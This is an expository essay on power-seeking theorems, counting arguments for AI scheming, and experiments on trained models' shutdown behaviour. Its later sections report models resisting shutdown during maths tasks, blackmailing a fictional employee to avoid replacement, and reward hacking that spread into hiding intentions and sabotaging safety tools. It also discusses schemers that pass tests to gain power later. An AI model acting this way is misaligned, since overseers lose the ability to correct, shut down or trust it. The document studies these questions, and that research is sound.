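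The 2026 paper makes three objections to the theorems. Two of them, that the theorems concern shutdown and not takeover and that the danger may have an easy fix, were among the five general objections that Thorstad (2024) raised against two models in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. The third is the permutation argument, which was not on that list. The 2026 paper leaves out the second model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, which concerns an agent that moves resources between regions of the universe. It also adds a critique of informal arguments that AI systems will be dangerously misaligned.

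One of the other three objections from 2024, the "wise fool problem", is that the models assume agents are clever enough to defeat humanity but describe their minds with simple reinforcement learning. This has little force against Turner and Tadepalli, whose theorem covers many kinds of decision-maker. The other two are that the theorems assume almost nothing about what designers do, and that they concern agents without moral understanding. The 2026 paper uses both as reasons to doubt that an agent could easily have had permuted values.

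### Reward and the goals an agent learns

Turner came to doubt the theorems' relevance for a different reason. In May 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post that explains the first paper. Turner wrote that the post was "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", and criticized its account of what reward does in training. The note refers readers to Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which argues that reward shapes a policy without necessarily becoming the policy's goal.

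The point is easiest to see in the formula that a common family of training methods uses. After the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the method changes the network's weights $w$ by roughly

$$\Delta w = \eta\, A\, \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a \mid s).$$

Here $\pi_w(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the network gives to the action, $\eta$ is the step size, and $A$ measures how much better the result was than expected. Reward enters only through $A$, which determines how strongly the update makes the action more or less likely. The network doesn't have to represent the reward, let alone pursue it. For example, the CoinRun agent received rewards for reaching coins but learned to run to the end of the level.

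The proofs rely on permuting rewards, but permuting them can change which policy is optimal without changing what training produces. Suppose an agent learns only from its own experience and never visits the shutdown state in training. The reward for shutdown then never enters an update, so developers could raise it from zero to a million and get the same network, even though an optimal policy would switch to shutdown.

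Another critic had argued online that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would need infinite computing power, and that studying such policies would mislead people about real agents. Turner initially defended the theorems as a simplified first step, but conceded the point in a later comment. Turner added that the theorems still offer some interesting insight into the internal utility functions an agent might plan with.

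If training gives an agent a goal and the agent plans well for it, the theorems can still be applied to that goal instead of the training reward. The 2023 note also credits the follow-up work by Turner and Tadepalli with moving away from optimal policies and treating reward functions more realistically, so it doesn't reject the whole line of research.

### Cycles, reversible actions and chance

The critic who proposed the action log also complained that readers need about 20 definitions to work out which environments the theorems cover. The critic said the theorems often don't apply where an agent can reverse its actions, where states form cycles, or where chance plays a part. The conditions in the paper largely support this claim, although shutdown is the case that best fits those conditions.

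The theorems do not cover choices that the agent can fully reverse. The result about POWER at every discount rate requires that the agent cannot return to its starting state after the less powerful action. The result for agents that maximize average reward requires that the two actions lead to separate sets of long-run patterns. If an agent can step left, come back and then go right, both steps lead to the same patterns, so this condition fails. Shutdown meets both conditions because an agent cannot undo it.

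Cycles matter because the theorem about larger sets of patterns requires that no other useful pattern shares states with the sets it compares. A loop that passes through both regions can violate this condition. But the corollary about shutdown compares one pattern with all the rest, so no other pattern is left that could violate it.

Even where that corollary holds, it can be a poor guide to what an agent will do next. Suppose a one-way street has five positions. The agent may stop at any of them or drive on, and the last position is shutdown. The first position has the most POWER, because all five are still within reach. If the rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, a very patient agent leaves the first position with probability 80% but ends in shutdown with probability 20%. The critic stressed that most goals favour giving up POWER here, and Turner replied that most goals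 still avoid shutdown. Both are right, because most agents drive towards shutdown but stop before reaching it.

The objection about chance is more serious. The theorems allow random transitions, but exchanging states must exactly reproduce how often the agent visits each one. In a version of Pac-Man with a ghost that always moves at random, a surviving player can't settle into any single state with certainty. No surviving player's pattern of visits then matches that of staying in the single "game over" state, so the corollary about shutdown doesn't apply. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make their similarity condition hard to satisfy, and suggest future work on patterns that are "almost similar".

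When outcomes depend on chance, shutting down can be better than staying on for most arrangements of the rewards. Suppose an agent can shut down or enter a world where a coin toss puts it in one of two states at every step. If the three states have rewards of 1, 0 and 0, staying on is better in two of the three possible arrangements. If the rewards are 1, 1 and 0, shutting down is better in two of the three, because a certain reward of 1 is better than an average of 1/2. This agent has no control over anything once it stays on, so it is a poor model of a capable AI. But the example shows that being able to reach more states isn't enough to make staying on the better choice for most rewards.

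### Predicting agents with unknown goals

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent if we assumed very little about its desires. As Thorstad summarizes the results, such an agent would tend to preserve its options and current goals, and to leave less of the future to chance. Gallow doesn't find that it would seek power in any harmful sense. Disempowering humans might even reduce its options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with. An agent that tends to keep an option open also need not tend to make that option as secure as possible. It might keep a backup of itself without seizing every data centre that could store one.

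Gallow also warns that some definitions of power make instrumental convergence trivially true. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, then of course it is useful. Tarsney accepts that the basic results about power are elementary, but replies that they still have consequences: an agent that gains from more power will accept some risk to get it.

Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence contains an element of truth but may have limited predictive use. The clearest results apply when one choice offers everything that another offers and more. Real choices rarely meet this condition, because nearly every action closes off something. Turner and colleagues relax the condition by comparing options after relabelling the outcomes, but then the extra options can be worthless.

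Suppose going up gives outcomes X, Y and Z probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping X and Y turns the lottery above into the first one below, so going down offers a copy of going up plus an extra option. Yet an agent that prefers X to Y goes up, and one that prefers Y to X goes down. If both preferences are equally likely, the extra option doesn't change the odds of going down.

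Power-seeking is easier to predict when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, but Tarsney allows exceptions when the agent already expects very good results without more power or when the attempt would require too great a sacrifice. A forecast therefore needs information about the agent's opportunities as well as a count of its possible goals.

Tarsney also notes that Gallow and Thorstad mainly argue that the existing arguments don't establish harmful power-seeking, which doesn't show that AI agents won't seek power.

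### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar's theorem already accounts for some of these objections. It allows the learned goal to differ from the training reward, but requires it to fit the agent's behaviour in training. This answers the complaint that the theorems treat all goals alike, including those that training has clearly ruled out. It also partly answers Thorstad's example of the old lady, since good behaviour in training can rule out a preference for robbery in familiar situations. But such behaviour doesn't by itself rule out permuted values that differ only in situations the agent has never encountered.

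The objection still applies to the uniform draw from the remaining goals. The person in the example will also face new temptations but is not equally likely to give in to each, because character carries over from familiar situations to unfamiliar ones, much as a network's inductive bias does. The conclusion is also still about shutdown, not about taking control from humans.

The Dreamland objection also applies to this version. If a very patient agent could settle in any of 99 states, and there is one shutdown state, at least 99% of the remaining goals favour avoiding shutdown. But if the shutdown state is replaced by 9,900 Dreamland states that never occurred in training, only about 1% of the goals in each orbit favour settling outside Dreamland.

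### A vacuous bound and a majority count

Like the bound from learning theory, these theorems lack the information about training that a forecast needs. A bound of 13.6 on the generalization gap is compatible with any error rate, and a majority of 18 to 6 is compatible with any probability that a trained agent avoids shutdown.

One can calculate how strongly training would have to favour some goals to overturn a majority. Suppose that $m$ times as many members of an orbit favour avoiding shutdown as favour accepting it, and that training gives no member more than $c$ times its equal share of the probability. Then

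$$P(\text{the agent accepts shutdown}) \le \frac{c}{m+1}.$$

To make acceptance 90% likely, training would have to give the assignments that lead to it 3.6 times their equal share if the majority against them is 3 to 1, and 90 times if it is 99 to 1. The size of the majority is therefore somewhat informative, because it shows how selective training would have to be.

Neural networks can be far more selective than that. For the small network with seven yes-or-no inputs, there are about $3 \times 10^{38}$ possible functions. A function that turns up repeatedly in ten billion random draws of the weights must have roughly $10^{28}$ times its equal share of the probability, or more. Set against preferences of that size, a majority of 99 to 1 is small. But the comparison doesn't show which goals training prefers, and a strong preference could just as well favour avoiding shutdown. (Arguments that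 training will probably produce scheming raise the same problem, and critics have compared them to a failed argument that large networks must overfit.)

A generalization bound holds for whichever network training produces, even when the bound is too loose to be useful, whereas a majority count describes a set of possible goals and doesn't limit the behaviour of any particular agent. However, a vacuous bound gives no reason to expect failure, so people who forecast overfitting were relying on their own pessimism. The majority count does identify an expected outcome if all the goals in the set are equally likely.

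In this respect the count is closer to the average-case theorems than to the VC bound. Those theorems predicted results well for parities, which experimenters drew at random, but poorly for photographs, whose labels are far from random. Likewise, the count would predict well if training left an agent's goals for new situations close to random.

Developers can often tighten the bound for a finished network by compressing the network or using more training examples, even if they don't know why training produced it. In the power-seeking theorems, by contrast, adding states to an environment can increase the majority of goals for which seeking power is optimal, but it doesn't show how probable those goals are. To forecast whether a system will seek power, developers need evidence about which goals their training methods favour in situations that training didn't cover.

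## Counting arguments about AI goals and the comparison with overfitting

The main theoretical argument for expecting scheming, which means behaving well in training in order to pursue other goals later, also rests on counting possible goals. Carlsmith (2023) sets it out in detail in *Scheming AIs* and puts the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers use ordinary methods to train a somewhat better-than-human AI system that pursues goals and understands its own training. Critics reply that the same kind of count would wrongly imply that large neural networks must overfit.

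### The strict and the hazy argument

Suppose developers reward an AI system for the gold coins it collects during an episode, the stretch of time over which training puts pressure on its behaviour. Four kinds of model could earn a high reward:

- a model that wants gold coins in the episode, as the developers intended;
- a model that wants something else that nearly always comes with gold coins;
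- a model that wants the reward itself;
- a schemer, which wants something beyond the episode, such as as many paperclips as possible over all time, and collects coins because doing well in training will help it gain power later.

The first three need fairly specific goals to earn a high reward. A schemer could want paperclips, staples, happiness or almost anything else, provided that doing well in training is a good way to gain power. So among the models that earn a high reward, there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. Other things being equal, we should therefore expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument.

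The strict counting argument improves on the bare claim that good goals are rare, which ignores selection. Most arrangements of car parts are not a working car, but engineers can build cars because they don't arrange the parts at random. The strict argument allows for some selection by counting only models that earn a high reward, much as Krakovna and Kramar counted only goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training.

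Carlsmith doesn't endorse the strict argument, because its most natural reading treats training as a draw in which every one of these models has the same chance. If training prefers one kind of model as a whole, the number of models of each kind may matter little. Suppose Bob ate out in a town with ten Chinese restaurants, one Mexican and one Thai. If every restaurant is equally likely, he ate Chinese food with probability 83%. If every cuisine is equally likely, the figure is 33%, and if Bob loves Mexican food it is lower still. (Giving the four kinds of model equal chances would make a schemer 25% likely. That matches Carlsmith's overall estimate, but Carlsmith doesn't derive the estimate this way.)

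Selection can also overcome an enormous majority. If there were $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every other goal, 100 training steps could make the two kinds equally numerous, provided each step eliminated half of the remaining schemer-like goals and none of the others. A large training run may have more than a million steps. But the steps would have to favour non-schemers, and reward can't cause that if both kinds of model earn exactly the same amount.

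Carlsmith does take the hazy counting argument seriously. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn a high reward, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless we have a strong reason to think that training avoids them all. The number of goals still matters. A model might also behave well in training because it wants its lab's staff to get raises, but Carlsmith would give that story little weight because it requires one particular goal. Carlsmith describes the hazy argument as unprincipled and informal, but thinks that some version of the count underlies most other arguments for expecting schemers.

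### A count that predicts overfitting

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) makes a parallel argument about overfitting. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data, whereas a network that overfits can do almost anything on that data. So there are more networks that overfit, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

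They apply this to a network that Caballero and co-authors trained in 2022 to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible problems, and the answers run from 0 to 19,998, which makes 19,999 possible sums. A function from problems to answers picks one of those sums for each problem, so the number of functions is

$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 1.10 \times 10^{430{,}100{,}828}.$$

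The training set had 992 problems. Fixing the right answers to those still leaves about $2.75 \times 10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions, all with perfect training accuracy.

A function drawn at random from that set gets about one in 19,999 unseen problems right. Belrose and Pope tried to compute the share of functions with more than 50% test accuracy, but their software rounded it to zero. If the test covers all the unseen problems, the share can be calculated with logarithms and is roughly one in $10^{185{,}000{,}000}$. The trained network still generalized to new problems.

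The calculation is Wolpert's uniform average over labelings again, with 19,999 possible labels instead of two. It also implies that wider networks should generalize worse, because they can represent more functions. According to Belrose and Pope, wider networks usually generalize better and never worse, at least when engineers scale the training settings to the width. Nor can one rescue the count by supposing that networks can't represent the bad functions, since the experiments on poisoned networks found plenty of them. (Belrose and Pope also cite Miller and colleagues for the claim that training performance predicts test performance. Those results actually compare accuracy on old and new test data.)

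### Equal weight on what?

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns the same probability to every possible outcome when we have no reason to favour any of them. They argue that the rule works for dice only because people make dice to behave that way. Even for dice, it fails if we apply it to the angle at which a die comes to rest, because dice almost never stop on a corner. And if we divide the possibilities into "it happens" and "it doesn't", the rule gives every event a probability of 50%.

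The best-known example of the difficulty is a puzzle by the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle of radius $r$, and then draw a random chord of the circle. What is the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle? This happens exactly when the chord passes within $r/2$ of the centre, but the probability depends on how we draw the chord:

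- Pick two random points on the circle and join them. If we turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first point, the second point has to land on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3.
- Pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. The point has to lie in the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.
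- Pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The point has to lie in a disc of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

All three methods give equal weight to something, and the word "random" doesn't settle what it should be.

In May 2026, a LessWrong post applied the puzzle to AI goals. It argued that treating a future system's goal as a random draw from a space of goals replaces a complicated training process with a simplified map, and that maps distort areas, as when Greenland looks almost as large as Africa. The post accepted ignorance as a reason for uncertainty about an AI system's goals, but not for confidence in catastrophe.

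A commenter replied that the choice of weighting hardly matters, because goals that are friendly to humans are rare under almost any weighting not designed to favour them. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and answered that only a vanishingly small fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet it is not very hard for a selection process to produce legs. Their views ended up fairly close, with the author agreeing that a count is some evidence, but weaker evidence the further it is from how people really train AI systems.

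A result that holds under many weightings is better than one that holds under a single weighting, but the weightings the commenter had in mind describe systems before training has selected anything. Carlsmith points out that most settings of a network's parameters don't produce a working chatbot either, yet training still produces one. The rarity of friendly goals also doesn't show how common schemers are among the models that already do well in training, which is Carlsmith's question.

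### Whether a goal is a separate part

The philosopher Michael Huemer tries to save the principle of indifference by restricting it to the variables that explain the others. If a network had a separate "goal slot", and the contents of that slot explained everything the system did, Huemer's rule might let us assign equal probability to different goals but not to different answers to addition problems, in which case the comparison with overfitting would fail.

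Belrose and Pope reject this picture, which they call goal realism. Their view, goal reductionism, is that a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and that a goal is a convenient summary of the resulting behaviour. They argue that a general engine able to serve any goal would be inefficient because it would have to keep information that is useless for the task at hand. Networks trained as a whole for one task usually outperform networks assembled from reusable modules.

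Belrose and Pope also imagine a hospital where a language model proposes $N$ plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. This system could be described as having the goal of avoiding lawsuits. As $N$ increases, they expect it to pick plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating. They don't expect it to pick a plan to blackmail the administrators into cancelling all surgery, because the classifier learned from ordinary medical plans and wouldn't give such a plan an extreme score.

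The example shows that a system can have a component with an objective without cleverly pursuing that objective as a whole. It is less convincing for systems that plan as well as people do. In an online reply, Carlsmith describes someone who books a flight because they want to go to New York. The person represents that goal, and the representation explains the booking. One of the essay's authors later clarified that they hadn't meant to deny that some AI systems will be well described as having goals, and that this part of the essay was a fallback for readers who still accepted some form of indifference.

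Even a real goal slot wouldn't justify equal weights. Training might fill the slot with some goals far more often than with others.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, whose work Carlsmith cites as an example of the counting argument, replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. He gave readers an exercise in which some data points lie on a straight line. Many different programs compute that line, since we can add meaningless comments to any of them. Hubinger therefore thinks it is a mistake to argue that a learner will probably memorize the points because there is only one way to continue the line but many ways to memorize the points and do something else elsewhere.

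Suppose every program is 1,000 bits long. A program for the line needs 100 of those bits, a program that stores the points in a table needs 300, and the rest can be anything. Then $2^{900}$ programs compute the line and $2^{700}$ memorize the points. A program drawn at random is therefore $2^{200}$ times as likely to compute the line as to memorize the points, even though the line is one function and the memorizing programs may compute as many as $2^{700}$ different ones. Simple functions likewise occupied far more than their equal share of weight space in the experiments with randomly drawn weights.

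So a count of programs or weight settings needn't predict overfitting, and the addition example doesn't refute that kind of count. Steven Byrnes discusses what it would imply about scheming in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, where he argues that counting and simplicity are two ways of making the same argument. A specification that stops at "The goal is" and uses whatever random bits come next as the goal is shorter than one that continues with "helpfulness".

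One can turn this into a rough formula. If a suitable non-scheming goal takes $g$ bits to specify, and the extra machinery that a schemer needs takes $s$ bits, then

$$\frac{\text{number of schemers}}{\text{number of non-schemers}} \approx 2^{\,g-s}.$$

Schemers are in the majority only if $g$ is larger than the number of bits their extra machinery takes. Carlsmith suggests that $g$ may be small. A model that already has $2^{50}$ concepts needs only about 50 bits to specify one of them, so schemers would be in the minority if their extra machinery took more than 50 bits.

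Carlsmith also guesses that a schemer's extra reasoning uses a larger share of a model's resources than its simpler goal saves. If deciding to play along with training takes ten of the 10,000 steps a model can perform in sequence, it uses 0.1% of them. Storing a concept such as honesty takes at most about 0.0001% of a trillion-weight model. Carlsmith calls this a toy calculation, and it compares two different resources, computing steps and weights. Byrnes replies that we are only worried about AI systems that can already plan and deceive, so training will already have produced most of the machinery for this reasoning.

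Another commenter asked what counting still contributes once simplicity determines the weights. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, we can be confident that its bias is close to 0.6, even though nearly every possible value is wrong. The large number of wrong values doesn't mean that an estimate is probably wrong, because some values are much more probable than others.

Hubinger would accept a count over the weight settings of real networks, but concedes that nobody understands that space well enough to do it properly. Turner, a critic of the counting argument who had by then disowned the power-seeking theorems as a guide to alignment, similarly said that a repaired argument would have to estimate how much of weight space leads to scheming. One of the essay's authors added that a count does not rely on indifference if it is weighted by the distribution from which engineers actually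 draw a network's initial weights.

Ryan Greenblatt considered the comparison with overfitting a straw man. He agreed that we can't spread probability evenly over goals, but doubted that any serious version of the argument had relied on doing so, since its proponents talk about bits and complexity. Defenders of the essay pointed to a talk in which Hubinger compared a model that exactly shares human goals to Christ, and a schemer to Blaise Pascal, who behaves well for fear of punishment. Hubinger counted one Christ and a huge number of Pascals. That can't be a literal count of weight settings, because many settings compute the same function. Hubinger answered that the talk was simplified.

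Greenblatt also found mistakes in the talk but thinks there is a better argument behind it. To do well in training, a network has to make many predictions about the long run, but it needs to compute only one quantity that closely tracks its reward. So if one of its internal quantities became its goal at random, that goal would probably be about the long run. This argument has the advantage of being about the inside of a network rather than an abstract list of goals, but it still depends on how training picks the quantity.

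### From overfitting to scheming

Carlsmith's reply defends the hazy argument but does not fix the count. Carlsmith says it would have been reasonable to give overfitting substantial weight before anyone had tried large networks, even though the forecast turned out to be wrong. Suppose Bob's city has 1,000 cinemas and 100 golf courses, and we learn that he went golfing last week. We would have guessed wrong by counting venues, but we can infer little from that about where he had dinner. Carlsmith also asks what should replace indifference. If one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer and we know nothing more, it is tempting to give each of them a probability of about 0.1%.

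The failed forecast would be relevant to scheming if schemers lacked the property that makes trained networks generalize. Simplicity is the usual candidate. Belrose and Pope object that a simplicity argument would also favour overfitting, since a network could fit the training data and output a constant everywhere else. Carlsmith answers that fitting the data and then switching to a very different function doesn't seem simple. This is plausible, but it leaves open whether a schemer is simple.

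Belrose and Pope offer some direct evidence about inductive bias. Training tends to produce functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when subtle cues indicate that it could escape. They also say that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning hard to implement. Evidence of this kind could settle the question, but they give it only a few lines. The point about depth is weaker for language models that write out their reasoning, because they can spread a long chain over many passes through the network.

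Overfitting is also much easier to detect than scheming. An overfitted network makes mistakes on held-out data, so developers notice and change the data or the settings. Several commenters argued that networks generalize the way people want partly because people keep adjusting them until they do. A competent schemer would pass the same tests as an honest model, so success on ordinary test data is poor evidence of honesty, and developers would see no sign that anything needed adjusting.

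CoinRun is a closer comparison because it involves goals. The agent that ran to the end of the level learned to seek the coin once experimenters randomized the coin's position in a couple of percent of its training episodes. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay notes that astronomically many strange policies would also have fitted those episodes, but the agent learned the intended one. This is further evidence that training doesn't pick uniformly from the goals that fit the data. Byrnes replies that such an agent is far from capable of scheming, so the experiment doesn't cover the case in which almost any goal would lead a model to behave well in training.

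The addition example refutes the inference from "most possible models have this property" to "training will probably produce a model that has it", because there the premise is true and the conclusion is false. Anyone who uses a counting argument therefore has to defend its weighting of models as a description of training. But Belrose and Pope also put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, and the failure of one argument for scheming can't justify a figure that low. They would need strong evidence that training disfavours schemers, and an answer to arguments about the path training takes, such as Carlsmith's suggestion that a model may acquire an ambitious long-term goal before it understands that it is in training.

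The two estimates rest on different conditions, so they aren't strictly comparable. Taken at face value, 25% and 0.1% differ by a factor of about 330 in odds, or a little over 8 bits. This difference is tiny compared with a majority of $2^{100}$ to 1, so even modest evidence about what training favours could matter more than the count. Carlsmith's reply also concedes that, with good evidence about inductive bias, it would matter much less whether counting arguments work without such evidence.

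## What trained models do about shutdown and power

Researchers have looked for evidence about which goals training produces in simple game-playing agents and in language models. They completely control the rewards of the game-playing agents. Language models are closer to the systems people worry about, but they are much harder to interpret.

### What would test the theorems

A direct test would keep one environment fixed, train an agent on each of many reward functions, and count how many agents keep their options open. For example, an experimenter could give agents a choice between shutdown and a room with three states, and train one agent on each of the 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four states. If every agent were optimal, 75% would avoid shutdown. A different share among the trained agents would reveal a bias in the learning method.

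Even a perfect match would leave the main dispute open, because the experimenter would have chosen to use all 24 assignments equally often.

Krakovna and Kramar's theorem suggests a harder test, since it concerns a choice that never came up in training. Researchers could train many agents without a shutdown option, then offer them one and see what they do. If training drew uniformly from the goals that fit its data, nearly all the agents would avoid shutdown, provided they had many other states to settle in. If inductive bias matters more, nearly all the agents might still make the same choice, but that choice could be either to shut down or to avoid it.

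POWERplay, a software package that Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI released in 2022, calculates POWER in gridworlds, small environments where an agent moves between squares. *The Veto Variable* cites the package as a measurement of power-seeking incentives, but POWER assumes an optimal agent, so POWERplay's results don't show what a learning agent will do.

In 2024, Elliott Thornley and co-authors trained agents in gridworlds with a button that delays shutdown. Agents with ordinary rewards consistently chose one episode length. The researchers then trained agents with a reward that shrank whenever an agent repeated a length it had recently chosen. These agents chose between a short and a long episode more or less at random, and still collected coins efficiently in both. So developers can train an agent not to favor a particular shutdown time, at least in a tiny world. Turner and colleagues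 permute reward functions that assign a fixed number to each state, so this reward, which depends on the agent's past choices, isn't among them.

### Learned goals that differ from the reward

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Lauro Langosco and co-authors, describes the CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level after experimenters had moved the coin. In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

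In another experiment in that paper, an agent collected keys as a resource for opening chests. It earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so every key was worth collecting. The test levels had more keys than chests, and the agent kept collecting keys it couldn't use.

This agent had apparently come to value keys for themselves, because they had always been useful in training. Its hoarding resembles what instrumental convergence would predict, but an optimal agent that wanted chests would collect only the keys it needed. Such a result depends on which things occurred together in the training levels, which the theorems don't describe.

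Newer work finds unintended generalization in language models too. For *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained an experimental model on real coding environments, where it learned to earn the reward by cheating instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. The model also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, which nobody had trained it to do, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. When the training prompt described the cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The reward for cheating was the same in both cases, so the reward function alone wasn't enough to predict what the model would learn. This supports Turner's later doubts about treating reward as an agent's goal.

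### Four causes that look alike

A language model that keeps working after a message announces its shutdown might do so for several reasons. Experimenters can try to tell these reasons apart by changing one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | Change that should reduce the resistance |
|---|---|
| Instrumental reasoning: staying on helps the model reach a goal | Letting the model reach the goal before it shuts down |
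| A habit of finishing tasks, which training rewarded | Rewarding models for stopping when told |
| Imitation of text about AI systems that resist shutdown | Changing that text, or the character the model plays |
| Ambiguous instructions | Stating which instruction has priority |

The power-seeking theorems cover only instrumental reasoning, which means choosing actions because they serve a goal. They cover behavior caused by rewards for finishing tasks only if those rewards give the model a goal that it then acts on. They don't cover behavior caused by a role copied from fiction or by an unclear prompt.

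### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran the best-known shutdown experiment. Jeremy Schlatter and co-authors tested 13 models. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) calls their study the most comprehensive assessment so far. The models requested and solved maths problems one at a time. Partway through, they received a message that the next request would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

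The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the instruction was to comply even if this interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

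Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment designed to find the cause. It used a stricter measure, which counted a model as compliant only if it immediately made the request that would shut it down. The results below are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs in each setting.

| Setting | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Shutdown warning during the task, no earlier instruction about it | 7% |
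| Prompt tells the model in advance to comply | 84% |
| Prompt also gives shutdown priority over the task | 100% |
| As above, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original prompt, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three settings, over 500 runs each. With no failures in 1,000 runs, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, but only for that prompt in that environment. Palisade's own clarified prompts worked less well when the DeepMind team tried them.

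No model resisted once the maths was done or when it learned that it would be wiped, although a strong desire to survive would still have given it a reason to. The DeepMind team concludes that unclear instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive, though it doesn't rule out a mild preference for survival. The models may also not have taken the threat seriously. In a third of the runs where Gemini didn't comply under the original prompt, its written reasoning mentioned the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

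A critic replied in an online discussion that the experiment does show instrumental convergence. The critic argued that the models avoided shutdown because it would have kept them from finishing their task, and that a clear instruction merely outweighed that reasoning in one case. Another participant distinguished a narrow form of instrumental convergence, in which shutdown obstructs the model's assigned task, from a general form, in which training leaves the model inclined to preserve itself regardless of the task. This participant thought the narrow form and a tendency to follow instructions explained all the results. The critic saw no real difference between the two forms, because more reasoning will lead a model to the same conclusion on more tasks.

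The distinction matters for the theorems, which compare many goals in one environment. In this experiment, every model had much the same task, and staying on was the obvious way to finish it. A single goal that shutdown obstructs is enough to explain the resistance, so the experiment provides no evidence about how common such goals are. It also cannot distinguish instrumental reasoning from a habit of finishing tasks, because under either explanation a model allowed to finish first would have no occasion to resist.

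Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but denies that this gives much reason to expect them to resist when their actions would cause a catastrophe. Palisade's experiment used a single kind of task with nothing harmful at stake, and better instructions largely fixed the problem. Thorstad also says the problem is mainly with Grok 4. That is true when the prompt asks for compliance, but without that request, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4.

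### Blackmail under threat of replacement

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and co-authors at Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers access to a fictional company's emails. The emails revealed a conflict with the model's assigned goal, a plan to replace the model, or both. In the best-known version, the emails also showed that the person planning the shutdown was having an affair, and many models threatened to expose it. According to The Jerusalem Post, Claude Opus 4 committed blackmail or similar misconduct in up to 96% of the tested scenarios.

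The experimenters left the model almost no harmless way to avoid replacement, so the blackmail rates don't measure how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary work. In a control with neither a conflict nor a plan to replace the model, the models didn't blackmail anyone. But some did when the replacement would have pursued the same goal. An agent that cared only about that goal would have had little reason to object to being replaced, so loyalty to the assigned task can't be the whole explanation.

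In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) now mainly blame the behaviour of Anthropic's own models on a gap in safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. In an unfamiliar situation with tools and a dramatic plot, the model apparently fell back on what it learned in pretraining, where it had learned to predict large amounts of text. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traces the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on survival. Kutasov and colleagues had also considered whether safety training had accidentally encouraged the behaviour, or whether the behaviour had spread from training on other tasks.

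Several results support this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Extra training on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the misbehaviour, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Further reinforcement learning improved the models' behaviour, which counts against rewards as the source of the problem.

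The name is the most informative of these because changing it doesn't alter which actions would save the model from replacement. Instrumental reasoning alone therefore gives no reason to expect the change to make a difference. But imitation and instrumental reasoning can work together, since a model may have learned from stories how an AI system reasons about its own survival.

Kutasov and colleagues also compared ways to remove the behaviour. Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22% of runs, averaged over three tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%, but including ethical reasons for declining in the examples lowered it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which the model advised users about their own dilemmas worked equally well.

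Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like those in the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios. A low rate on a known test can therefore be a poor guide to a model's behaviour elsewhere, which parallels the problem of distribution shift in learning theory.

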